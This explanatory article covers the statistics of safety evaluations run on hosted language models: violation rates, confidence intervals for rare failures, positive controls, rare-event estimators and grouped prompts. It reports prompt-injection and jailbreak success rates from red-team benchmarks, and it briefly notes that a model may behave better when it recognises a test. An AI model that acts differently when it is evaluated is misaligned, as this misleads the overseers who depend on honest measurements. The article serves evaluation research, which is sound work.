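# Statistical reliability and reproducibility of safety evaluations run against changing model APIs

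## What a safety evaluation of a hosted model measures

A safety evaluation of a language model measures how often the model produces output that its developer wants to prevent, such as working malware or instructions for making a weapon. The evaluator sends the model a set of test prompts, collects the responses and counts the failures. When the evaluator acts as an attacker, the exercise is called red teaming. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), every major AI company now publishes such results before it releases a model, and regulators have begun to treat them as the main empirical basis for oversight.

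Many of the most capable models run only on their provider's computers. Outside evaluators reach them through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and never hold the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. They therefore test an *endpoint*, which means the address at which a provider serves a model and everything behind it, including the weights, hidden instructions, filters, routing and serving software. Medicine and the social sciences worked out most of the statistics needed for such a test long ago. The main difficulties here are that the failures that matter most are often rare and that the endpoint can change from week to week under the same name.

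### The path of one request

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an endpoint will help write malware. The evaluator starts with a base prompt that asks for malware directly, and may transform it, for example by translating it or putting it in a story. The evaluator's program adds a model name, a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is.

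Evaluators can request a hosted model by an *alias*, which the provider may point at newer versions, or by a *snapshot*, a name that usually includes a date and is meant to stay fixed. In OpenAI's *Changelog* for July 2026, "gpt-5.6" is an alias that sends requests to a model called "gpt-5.6-sol". A name without a date can be either kind. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the newest dated snapshot, whereas "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a snapshot.

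Once the request arrives, a router directs it to the software that runs the model. The provider may add its own instructions before the evaluator's, and outsiders may never see them. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user accepted that such text could stay secret and asked only for a dated snapshot that would not change after results were published. A safety classifier, a filter that looks for forbidden content, can stop the request before the model writes anything or cut the response off partway. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that on Claude models with these classifiers, a blocked request returns an ordinary successful response with the stop reason "refusal" and, in most cases, a policy category such as "cyber" or "bio". A refusal by the model itself can carry the same stop reason. According to an Anthropic billing guide, developers can use the category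 to identify which classifier acted, but the category can be empty, so they sometimes cannot tell.

A developer can also request a fallback, which has a different model answer a request that the classifier blocked. In the default mode, the provider chooses the fallback model, and Anthropic does not publish the routing for each model. For about an hour afterwards, later turns of the same conversation may go straight to the fallback model. Each response includes the name of the model that answered, but an evaluator who uses the fallback and saves only the text will attribute the fallback model's answers to the model being tested.

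The last stop is the *grader*, the person, rule or model that decides whether the response is a violation.

| Part of the path | What the evaluator can see | What the evaluator can fix |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompt and its transformation | All of it | All of it |
| Model name, system prompt, sampling settings | All that the evaluator sent | Whatever the endpoint accepts |
| Router and serving software | Little beyond the name of the model that answered | Nothing |
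| Provider's hidden instructions | Only what the provider publishes | Nothing directly |
| Input and output filters | That a filter acted, and often the policy category | Whether a fallback model may answer |
| Weights | The model's name | The choice of a snapshot, while the provider still serves it |
| Grader | All of it, unless the grader is a hosted model too | The rule, or the grader's own snapshot |

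A *defence* is any measure meant to prevent a harmful output. As the table shows, refusal training shapes the model's weights, filters check its inputs and outputs, and hidden instructions can add further restrictions. The evaluator's count measures all of these defences together, but a snapshot fixes only some of them. Anthropic promises that the weights behind a model name stay fixed, but says that the router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic can change, occasionally with "minor differences in observable behavior". An evaluator testing the classifiers themselves would have to measure how minor those differences are.

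### What a violation rate belongs to

A *trial* is the unit that the evaluator counts once. The *violation rate* is the share of trials in which the system produces what the defence should prevent. Researchers also call it the harm rate or the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that "attack success rate" is misleading, because most published rates give the share of attack *goals* that the tester achieved, and a tester may have made many attempts at each goal.

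A trial can be a single response, a prompt with all the responses to it, a whole conversation, or a testing campaign. For skilled human testing, Kaur insists on counting the whole campaign as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the previous reply, has run one trial. A second trial means starting over with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first.

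The choice can change a result beyond recognition. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives three rates from that benchmark:

- 4.7% when the trial is one attempt,
- 33.6% when the trial is an attacker with ten attempts,
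- 63% when the trial is an attacker with 100 attempts.

All three rates describe the same model, so a headline could call it 95% secure or broken more often than not. Newer models have lower rates, but the rates still rise with repeated attempts. On a different benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeed 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen, according to figures quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

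Besides the number of attempts, the rate depends on the system the model runs in, its safeguards, the attack procedure and the grader. According to figures VentureBeat took from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical report that accompanies its release, prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. In a system that operates a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards, and the rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough (2026)* argues against reporting only one setting of an attack, because rates vary substantially with the wording of the template and the number of conversation rounds. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into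 rarely used languages on 150 request-model pairs. They found 144 successes when the grader only looked for refusal phrases, but 4 when a language model applied a written rubric.

A violation rate therefore applies only to a particular combination of endpoint, prompts, procedure, number of attempts, grader and date. Kaur argues that a harm rate is not a property of the model, since changing the procedure or the scoring rule changes the rate even when the model stays the same. One practical response is to publish several figures instead of one. *Safety Under Scaffolding (2026)* proposes a grid with a row for each kind of safety test and a column for each deployment configuration, meaning the software that a developer wraps around the model. The grid covers two of the six items, so the other four still have to be reported beside it.

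### Three questions that one number seems to answer

If an evaluator sends 400 different prompts once each and counts 40 violations, the violation rate for those responses is 10%. Readers nearly always want that figure to describe a larger *population*, the full set of cases that the claim is about. The cases tested are a *sample* from that population. Different claims have different populations, and each needs its own kind of sampling.

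The narrowest claim is about how this system performs on these 400 prompts. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the equivalent quantity for question-and-answer tests "benchmark accuracy" in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards agency NIST. Because the prompts are fixed, the only source of chance is that the system can respond differently to the same prompt each time. The evaluator therefore needs repeated responses to every prompt, but no new prompts.

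A broader claim concerns how the system would perform on similar prompts, which Keller and colleagues call "generalized accuracy". Here the test prompts are a sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, supposes that they were drawn at random from an unseen, infinite "super-population" of questions. The claim requires many separately drawn prompts and a description of the population they came from. Few test sets are drawn at random. People write them, often from a modest number of templates, so "similar" means little more than "what the same people would have written next". Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that evaluators describe the population in advance through a threat model that specifies which harmful requests are in scope and how often each kind occurs, what counts as success, and what resources and information the attacker has.

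Companies and regulators care most about how the system will perform in deployment. A claim about that requires either a sample of the requests the deployed system will receive or an argument that links the test prompts to those requests. Without either, a clean test puts no upper limit on harm in use. Kaur shows this by constructing a case in which all the harm comes from requests that users send constantly but the test almost never samples. Every test prompt can then pass while nearly every real request fails.

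That case is extreme, but the gap between tests and use can be measured. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Kaur concedes that this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the queries came from ordinary use, which attacks should not resemble. The test prompts should instead be compared with real attack traffic, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of it. Attackers also adapt to the defences they meet, so even a perfect sample of last month's traffic could be out of date. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety? (2026)* concludes that present benchmarks do not adequately support claims about deployment, and asks for calibration against deployment data, which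 outside evaluators of a hosted model rarely have.

### Random error and bias

If the evaluator drew another 400 prompts from the same population, the count would probably not be 40 again. The *standard error* is the typical size of this chance variation in the estimate. For independent trials with two possible outcomes, violation or no violation, Miller gives it as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the observed rate and $n$ is the number of trials. Here it is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/400} = 0.015$, or 1.5 percentage points.

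A *confidence interval* is a range around the estimate, calculated from the standard error. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, which here gives 7.1% to 12.9%. The 95% means that, over many repeated studies, 95% of the intervals computed this way should contain the true rate. *Coverage* is the share that actually do. It can fall well below 95% when the formula's assumptions fail, as this simple formula's do when violations are very rare. Quadrupling the number of prompts to 1,600, with the same observed rate, halves the standard error and narrows the interval to between 8.5% and 11.5%.

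More responses to the same prompts buy less. Let $x$ be a prompt's own long-run violation rate and $\sigma^2$ the variance of single responses to it (variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread). With $n$ prompts and $K$ responses to each, it follows from Miller's analysis that the squared standard error for the population of similar prompts is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathrm{E}[\sigma^2]/K}{n}.$$

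Repeating each prompt reduces only the second term, the variance among responses to the same prompt. In Miller's worked example, where the prompts' rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two responses per prompt cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of responses can cut it by more than two thirds. For the narrower claim about these particular prompts, the first term disappears because the prompts are fixed, so the two claims have different intervals. NIST's *New Report*, which announces the work by Keller and colleagues, presents a test on which some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not across the wider population.

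When a study compares two systems, a *false positive* is a reported difference that doesn't exist, and a *false negative* is a real difference that the study misses. For a grader, a false positive is a harmless response counted as a violation, and a false negative is a violation that the grader misses. *Power* is the probability that a study detects a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. It is often low. Kaur calculates that AdvBench's 520 prompts give only 22.6% power to detect a fall in the violation rate from 1% to 0.5%, and that 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts for each model.

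All of this concerns random error, which more trials reduce. *Bias* is error that pushes every repetition of a study in the same direction, and more trials don't reduce it. Suppose the true rate in the example is 10%, but the grader catches 80% of real violations and also flags 5% of harmless responses. The measured rate will then average 12.5%, with 8 points from real violations and 4.5 from false alarms. If a study with 400 trials measures 12.5%, its interval runs from 9.3% to 15.7%, which contains the true rate. With 1,600 trials and the same measured rate, the interval narrows to between 10.9% and 14.1%, which excludes the true rate.

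Prompts can introduce bias too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, which included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. For the ten prompts in the political activities category, they judged that a compliant answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, would be borderline in seven and would not break it in two. A model that answers such questions helpfully gets a high violation rate, and adding more prompts of the same kind would not correct the bias. A hosted endpoint adds a source of bias that a model run locally does not have. If the provider loosens a filter halfway through a test, the change affects every later trial, and the standard error does not capture it because it assumes that trials vary independently around one fixed rate.

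## Confidence intervals when violations are rare or absent

The formula in the previous section gave a sensible interval for 40 violations in 400 trials because 40 is a fairly large count. Safety tests often find only a few violations or none, and the formula is unreliable in those cases. With three violations in 100 independent trials, the observed rate is 3% and the usual 95% interval extends from −0.3% to 6.3%, although no rate can be negative. With no violations in 100 trials, the standard error is $\sqrt{0 \times 1/100} = 0$, so the interval has no width, which would mean that 100 clean trials prove the system never fails.

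### Four intervals for a small count

Statisticians call this the *normal interval*, because it assumes that estimates from repeated studies follow the bell-shaped normal distribution around the true rate. Its width depends on the observed rate, so a study with no violations reports no uncertainty. If the true rate is 1%, an expected $0.99^{100} = 37\%$ of studies with 100 trials will have no violations and report an interval from 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate. The interval also excludes the true rate in the few studies with six or more violations. The nominal 95% interval therefore covers the true rate in only 63% of studies.

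A larger test is no more likely to find a violation if violations are proportionally rarer. With 1,000 trials and a true rate of 0.1%, 37% of studies would find no violations, the same as with 100 trials and a rate of 1%, because the expected number of violations is one in both cases.

The *Wilson interval* keeps the normal distribution but computes the standard error differently. For each possible true rate $p$, the evaluator works out the standard error that $p$ would imply, and keeps $p$ if the observed rate $\hat p$ lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. The rates that survive form the interval

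$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

With no violations the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit simplifies to $z^2/(n+z^2)$. For 100 trials that is 3.84/103.84, or 3.7%.

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* drops the normal distribution and uses exact binomial probabilities. After $x$ violations, its upper limit is the rate $p$ at which a count of $x$ or fewer would have a probability of only 2.5%:

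$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k} = 0.025.$$

The lower limit is the rate at which a count of $x$ or more would have that probability. It is 0 when $x$ is 0.

A Bayesian evaluator starts from a prior, a distribution that describes beliefs about the violation rate before the test. If the prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the posterior, which is the updated distribution after $x$ violations in $n$ trials, is a Beta distribution with parameters $1+x$ and $1+n-x$. The *Beta-posterior interval* is the middle 95% of that distribution. A reader who accepts the prior can say that the true rate has a 95% probability of being in this interval, which a confidence interval doesn't allow.

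| Interval | 0 violations in 100 | 3 violations in 100 | Coverage when the true rate is 1% and n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% to 0% | −0.3% to 6.3% | 63% |
| Wilson | 0% to 3.7% | 1.0% to 8.5% | 92% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 3.6% | 0.6% to 8.5% | 98% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 0.03% to 3.6% | 1.1% to 8.4% | 92% |

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested these methods by simulation. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal interval for large samples. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 test results for each rate at each of four sample sizes, from 3 trials to 100. Even with 100 trials, the nominal 95% normal interval covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Beta-posterior intervals stayed close to their nominal coverage at every sample size.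 Bowyer and colleagues recommend either, since both are easy to compute, and consider Clopper-Pearson needlessly wide.

The 92.5% average understates the problem for safety tests because it covers true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, most of them far from zero, where the normal interval works tolerably. At a true rate of 1%, the normal interval's coverage is 63%, as the table shows. The case against Clopper-Pearson is also weaker near zero, because the Wilson and Beta-posterior intervals can fall below 95% coverage there, whereas Clopper-Pearson never does. In the table's example, those two intervals miss the true rate when a study finds three or more violations, because the whole interval then lies above it. An evaluator who wants to claim that a system fails *at least* so often should therefore prefer Clopper-Pearson. For an upper limit, which safety claims usually need, the three methods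 agree to within about a tenth of a percentage point in both examples.

The choice of prior can matter more than the choice among these three. Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative to the uniform prior, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1, which lowers the upper limit after 100 trials with no violations from 3.6% to about 2.5%.

Published charts often show less uncertainty than even the normal interval would. According to Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, AI laboratories that draw error bars almost always draw one standard error on each side. These bars have nominal coverage of about 68%, and many charts don't label them.

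### What a clean result excludes

A simple rule gives the upper limit after a clean test. A system with violation rate $p$ passes $n$ independent trials without a violation with probability $(1-p)^n$. To find the rate at which a clean result would be a 5% fluke, set

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. This is the *rule of three*, which Kaur traces to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 100 clean trials, it gives an upper limit of 3%. Clopper-Pearson gave 3.6% because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error on each side, which turns the 3 into 3.7. A report should state whether its upper limit is one-sided or comes from a two-sided interval.

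The same rule also gives the number of trials a test needs. Excluding a rate of 1% takes 299 trials without a violation, since $0.99^{299}$ is just below 0.05, and excluding 0.1% takes 2,995. With a two-sided interval, the first figure rises to 368. An evaluator who wants to allow one violation and still exclude 1% needs 473 trials, and has to choose that plan before seeing the results.

A test that is too small often passes a system that it should fail. Kaur calls this false certification, and its probability is again $(1-p)^n$. On the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a system with a 1% violation rate would produce no violations in 0.5% of tests, while one with a 0.1% rate would produce none in 59%. A laboratory with a clean AdvBench result could report, with 95% confidence, a violation rate of at most 0.57%, or one in 174, on prompts of this kind. This bound is more informative than "no harmful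 outputs observed" and requires no new data.

An upper bound of one in 174 is weak assurance for a widely used product. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million per message would occur about 2,500 times daily. Ruling out that rate by counting violations would take about three million independent trials without one, all resembling real traffic.

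### The limit of a fixed benchmark

Kaur, who works in the research laboratory of the security company APIsec, argues in a preprint that for sufficiently rare failures no affordable benchmark can provide useful evidence of safety. The argument has five premises:

1. The evaluator compares two hypotheses. Under "elevated risk" the violation rate is $p_u$, and under "acceptable risk" it is a lower rate, $p_s$. Kaur usually makes $p_s$ half of $p_u$, because safety reports most often claim a 50% improvement.
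2. A result is worth as much as it shifts the odds between the two hypotheses.
3. A clean result is useful only if it multiplies the odds of elevated risk by some threshold $\tau$ or less. With $\tau = 0.5$, it must at least halve them.
4. Trials are approximately independent and share one fixed rate, under one fixed scoring rule.
5. No evaluator can afford more than a certain number of trials, which Kaur sets at 100,000 for illustration.

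The amount by which a clean result multiplies the odds is its *likelihood ratio*,

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n}.$$

The fraction's numerator, raised to the power $n$, is the probability that an elevated-risk system passes with no violations, and the denominator, raised to the same power, is that probability for an acceptable system. With 520 prompts and violation rates of 1% for the elevated-risk system and 0.5% for the acceptable one, the ratio is 0.07, so a clean result divides the odds of elevated risk by nearly 14. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. An evaluator who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely would then still give elevated risk a probability of 44% after a clean result.

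Setting $\Lambda_0$ equal to $\tau$ and solving for the rate gives the boundary. Writing $r$ for $p_s/p_u$ and $N$ for the largest affordable test,

$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln\tau}{N(1-r)} = \frac{0.693}{100{,}000 \times 0.5} \approx 1.4\times10^{-5},$$

or about one in 72,000. Below that rate, a clean benchmark of 100,000 prompts can't even halve the odds. A stricter standard raises the boundary. Kaur derives $\tau$ from the cost of a wrong decision: a regulator who starts from even odds, and considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay, needs a $\tau$ of 0.01. The boundary then rises to about one in 11,000.

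| Elevated violation rate | Clean trials to exclude it at 95% | Clean trials to halve the odds | Clean trials to divide the odds by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 138 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 13,862 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 138,629 | 921,028 |

Kaur's formulas and the sample sizes in this table are correct, but the paper contains some small slips. In the text, Kaur asks for more than 2,995 trials to exclude a rate of 0.1% with a 5% chance of error, and more than 4,603 with a 1% chance, when exactly 2,995 and 4,603 are enough. In one caption, Kaur also describes two amounts of evidence as two orders of magnitude apart, although the values given are 3.17 and 2.92 bits (one bit doubles or halves the odds). One interpretation is more doubtful. Kaur claims that when failures are fairly common, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed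 failure, carrying 1.4 times as many bits at a rate of 1% and 520 prompts. But in that example both results are evidence of acceptable risk, because an elevated-risk system would produce about five violations in 520 trials and an acceptable one two or three. Kaur mentions this in the body of the paper, but in the abstract describes the clean result as "outweighing a single reproduced failure", which suggests that the two results favour opposite hypotheses.

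The boundary also depends on what counts as useful. If acceptable risk means a rate near zero instead of half the elevated rate, the likelihood ratio becomes $(1-p_u)^n$, and with $\tau = 0.05$ the argument reduces to the rule of three. A test of 100,000 trials with no violations still excludes any rate above 3 in 100,000, but it can't distinguish a rate of 1 in 100,000 from half that rate. Kaur accepts that an upper limit is available at any sample size and that the mathematics is elementary.

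Evaluators have already far exceeded the ceiling of 100,000 trials, if each response counts as a trial. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to each of five open models and collected 10,000 responses per question, or more than three million per model. When Olmo-3-7B answered each question once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 0.3% of the questions. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 17.9%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 1.6% to 74.0%.

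Some of that rise could come from the automatic grader. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, 63% of questions will show at least one false violation after 10,000 attempts. The three million responses also cover only 313 questions, so they are not three million independent trials of the wider population of prompts. Kaur's ceiling is therefore much too low for claims about fixed prompts, but it remains plausible for claims about new ones, because adding a prompt takes more resources than collecting another response to an old one.

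### Why a clean result needs a positive control

The same reasoning applies to skilled red teaming, where the trial is a whole campaign. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the campaign produces a violation from an elevated-risk system, and $q_0$ the probability that it does so from an acceptable one. One clean campaign multiplies the odds of elevated risk by $(1-q_1)/(1-q_0)$. If $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is 0.1, this divides the odds by nine. A fixed benchmark comparing rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds as much. If $q_0$ is 0.85 instead, the campaign produces violations almost as often from an acceptable system as from an elevated-risk one, and a clean result divides the odds by only 1.5. A high attack success rate alone therefore doesn't make a test informative. Kaur chose these figures for illustration, and they don't come from a real campaign.

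An evaluator needs to know $q_1$ to use this formula but can't estimate it from a clean result, because the system may be safe, the attacks may be too weak, or the grader may miss violations. To separate these explanations, the evaluator can run the same procedure on a *positive control*, a model already known to fail. If only 20% of campaigns succeed against the control, an equally unsafe system would pass three campaigns in a row with probability $0.8^3$, or 51%, so three clean campaigns would be weak evidence of safety. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them.

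The success rate measured on a control needs an interval as well. If nine of ten campaigns against the control succeed, the Clopper-Pearson interval for $q_1$ extends from 55% to nearly 100%. If $q_1$ is 55% and $q_0$ is still 0.1, one clean campaign halves the odds instead of dividing them by nine. The evaluator also needs some estimate of $q_0$, for instance from a system there is good reason to trust. If no estimate is available, the cautious choice is to assume a high value.

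The control must also resemble the system being tested. Kaur points out that a model may behave better when it recognises a test, in which case a control that doesn't recognise it makes the procedure look more powerful than it is. If the system being tested is a hosted endpoint and the control is an open model running on local hardware, a successful attack on the control shows that the prompts and grader work, but not whether the same attack would get past the endpoint's input filter.

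### Estimating rates that are too low to count

Kaur says a method would move the boundary if the number of responses it needs grows more slowly than $1/p$ as the failure rate $p$ falls. Direct counting can't achieve this, because with $n$ responses the standard error of a small rate, relative to the rate itself, is about $1/\sqrt{np}$. Measuring a rate of one in 100,000 to within about a third therefore takes a million responses. Several research groups have developed methods that do better than direct counting.

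**Sampling from an unsafe copy.** Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a vector to its activations, the intermediate values that it computes while writing. The copy produces harmful responses much more often, and each response then counts in proportion to how likely the *original* model was to write it. With $k$ responses $x_i$ from the copy $q$, and $h(x_i)$ equal to 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate is

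$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Suppose 100 of 500 responses are harmful, and the copy was 1,000 times more likely than the original to produce each harmful one. The estimate is then $(100/500)/1{,}000$, or 0.02%. In the experiments, the method matched direct counting with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 were enough for rates around one in 10,000. At that rate, a direct count of 500 responses would usually include no harmful ones.

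The average over many repetitions is correct, but the estimate from a single run can be far too low if the original model fails in ways that the copy rarely reproduces. Importance sampling over prompts has a similar problem. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers rates between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$ and reports that the search often finds no prompt that triggers the rarest outputs, so the estimate falls to zero.

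**Copying risky drafts.** Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model, without the unsafe copy. Their program pauses generation at checkpoints and sorts the unfinished drafts into groups, using the model's internal representations to predict which ones may turn harmful. It duplicates drafts in the small risky groups and discards some from the large harmless ones, then adjusts the drafts' weights so that each group keeps its total weight. Suppose that 2 of 100 drafts look risky. The program might continue 50 copies of those two, each with a weight of 0.02/50, or 0.0004, and 50 of the other 98. If five of the risky drafts end in a violation and no others do, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups, though poor groups make it noisier.

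In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute a lower limit on how often a model responds harmfully to a given prompt. The possible responses form a tree that branches at every word. Their program explores the branches that look most likely to turn harmful and adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. The true rate can't be lower than that sum, so the limit holds with certainty rather than with 95% confidence. For a small Llama model and one prompt about explosives, the sum reached about six in ten million at one setting. Direct sampling with the same budget found no harmful responses, and its Clopper-Pearson interval extended from 0 to 4.9%.

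The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the budget of 1,000 tokens covered only about 70 complete responses. The gap between the two figures is a more serious limitation. A lower limit of six in ten million shows that the model can fail, but the true rate could be thousands of times higher. The method gives no upper limit of its own, so it can refute a claim of perfect safety but cannot support a claim that the failure rate is low. This experiment graded responses using a list of three keywords, so the lower limit is certain only for the appearance of those words.

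All three methods estimate a rate for one fixed prompt. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording can change a prompt's rate by several orders of magnitude, and they warn against using a single prompt's rate as a guide to deployment.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by Anthropic researchers, predicts how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger set. It first estimates each prompt's probability of producing the behaviour, which can be tiny without being zero. Because the method doesn't reduce each trial to a yes or no, 900 prompts with no violations provide more information than 900 zeros.

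Suppose each prompt has its own probability of producing a violation, and let $Q(n)$ be the value that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that $-\ln Q(n)$ should fall as a power of $n$. For example, suppose that $Q$ is $10^{-6}$ for one prompt in 100 and $10^{-4}$ for one in 1,000. The exponent of ten has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4, and should shrink by a third again each time $n$ grows tenfold. That predicts about 0.2% for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for one in 100,000. Jones and colleagues fit the power law to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

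When forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all tests of the worst prompt, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. The forecasts underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts. They have no confidence intervals and assume that future prompts resemble the tested ones, which doesn't hold when an attacker adapts to the defence.

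*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) presents RareTrap, a program that estimates the probability of rare, severe behavior using only prompts and responses. RareTrap generates 1,000 prompts from a defined random process and scores how severe each response is. It keeps the worst tenth, makes small changes to those prompts, and accepts a change only if the new response still scores above the cutoff for that tenth. Then it takes the worst tenth of the new set and repeats. The estimated probability is the product of the shares kept at each step.

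In one test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the severe event was a response of at least 6,000 tokens (words or word fragments). After three rounds that each kept a tenth of the responses, 23.3% of those remaining qualified, so the estimated rate is $0.1^3 \times 0.233$, or about 2.3 in 10,000. The run took 3,700 requests, and direct counting over that many would find fewer than one such response on average. Estimating an event ten times rarer takes 900 more requests with this method, but ten times as many with direct counting. Kaur said this kind of scaling would move the boundary.

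So far the method works only for behaviours that come in degrees. Eshra and colleagues measured excessive length and repetition, where a long response is a step towards a very long one. When a model flatly refuses a request for a weapon, there are no intermediate steps to measure, unless the grader awards partial scores and the model sometimes complies partially. The prompts are also artificial sequences of 40 tokens, which the program picks by their position in a small model's vocabulary. Replacing that small model can change the result by up to two orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their results as controlled comparisons, not as rates in real use, and claim accuracy only where they could check against direct counting.

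| Method | Access it needs | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Direct counting | Prompts and responses | Any rate, at a cost proportional to 1/p |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Weights | The rate for one prompt |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Internal representations, so in practice the weights | The rate for one prompt |
| Tree search (Nazeri and colleagues) | Weights | A lower limit for one prompt |
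| Tail extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | Word probabilities, or many responses to each prompt | The worst prompt in a larger set of the same kind |
| RareTrap (Eshra and colleagues) | Prompts and responses | The rate of a graded behaviour over artificial prompts |

A provider could run every method in the table on its own model, but those that need the weights would measure the model without the filters around it. Those filters can largely determine what an outside evaluator sees. In the Claude Sonnet 4.6 tests, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts, and still blocked about 30% after RareTrap had concentrated on the prompts that produced the longest responses.

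## Related prompts and repeated attempts

All the intervals in the previous section assume independent trials, meaning that for a given violation rate, the result of one trial doesn't help predict the result of another. Safety tests often break this assumption because evaluators write ten paraphrases of one request, translate a prompt into several languages, or collect five responses to the same prompt. A system that complies with one paraphrase will probably comply with the next, so the second result adds less information than a result on an unrelated request would.

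### The design effect

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this, because they often interview several people from the same village. Suppose a test consists of groups of $m$ related prompts. The *intraclass correlation* $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same group. It is 0 if prompts in a group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always give the same result. If one result has variance $v$, the total of $m$ independent results has variance $mv$. Correlation adds $\rho v$ for each of the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs in the group, which brings the total to

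$$mv\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of trials by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent trials that would provide as much information. With ten paraphrases per request and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$, so 500 prompts provide as much information as about 263 independent ones. Kaur also gives an example with 25 prompts per group and the same correlation, where the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample size is only 29% of the number of prompts.

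The effective sample size describes the variance of an estimate and is only a rough guide to which violation rates a clean result rules out. Kaur warns against using it in the Clopper-Pearson formula, which needs a whole number of independent trials, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own violation rate drawn from a Beta distribution. For 500 prompts with no violations, in 50 groups of ten, the one-sided 95% upper limit would be 0.60% if the prompts were independent. With a correlation of 0.1 within groups, the beta-binomial model gives 0.85%, while treating the test as 263 independent prompts gives 1.1%. If the correlation were 1, the test would amount to 50 independent trials and the limit would be 5.8%.

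### Standard errors for grouped prompts

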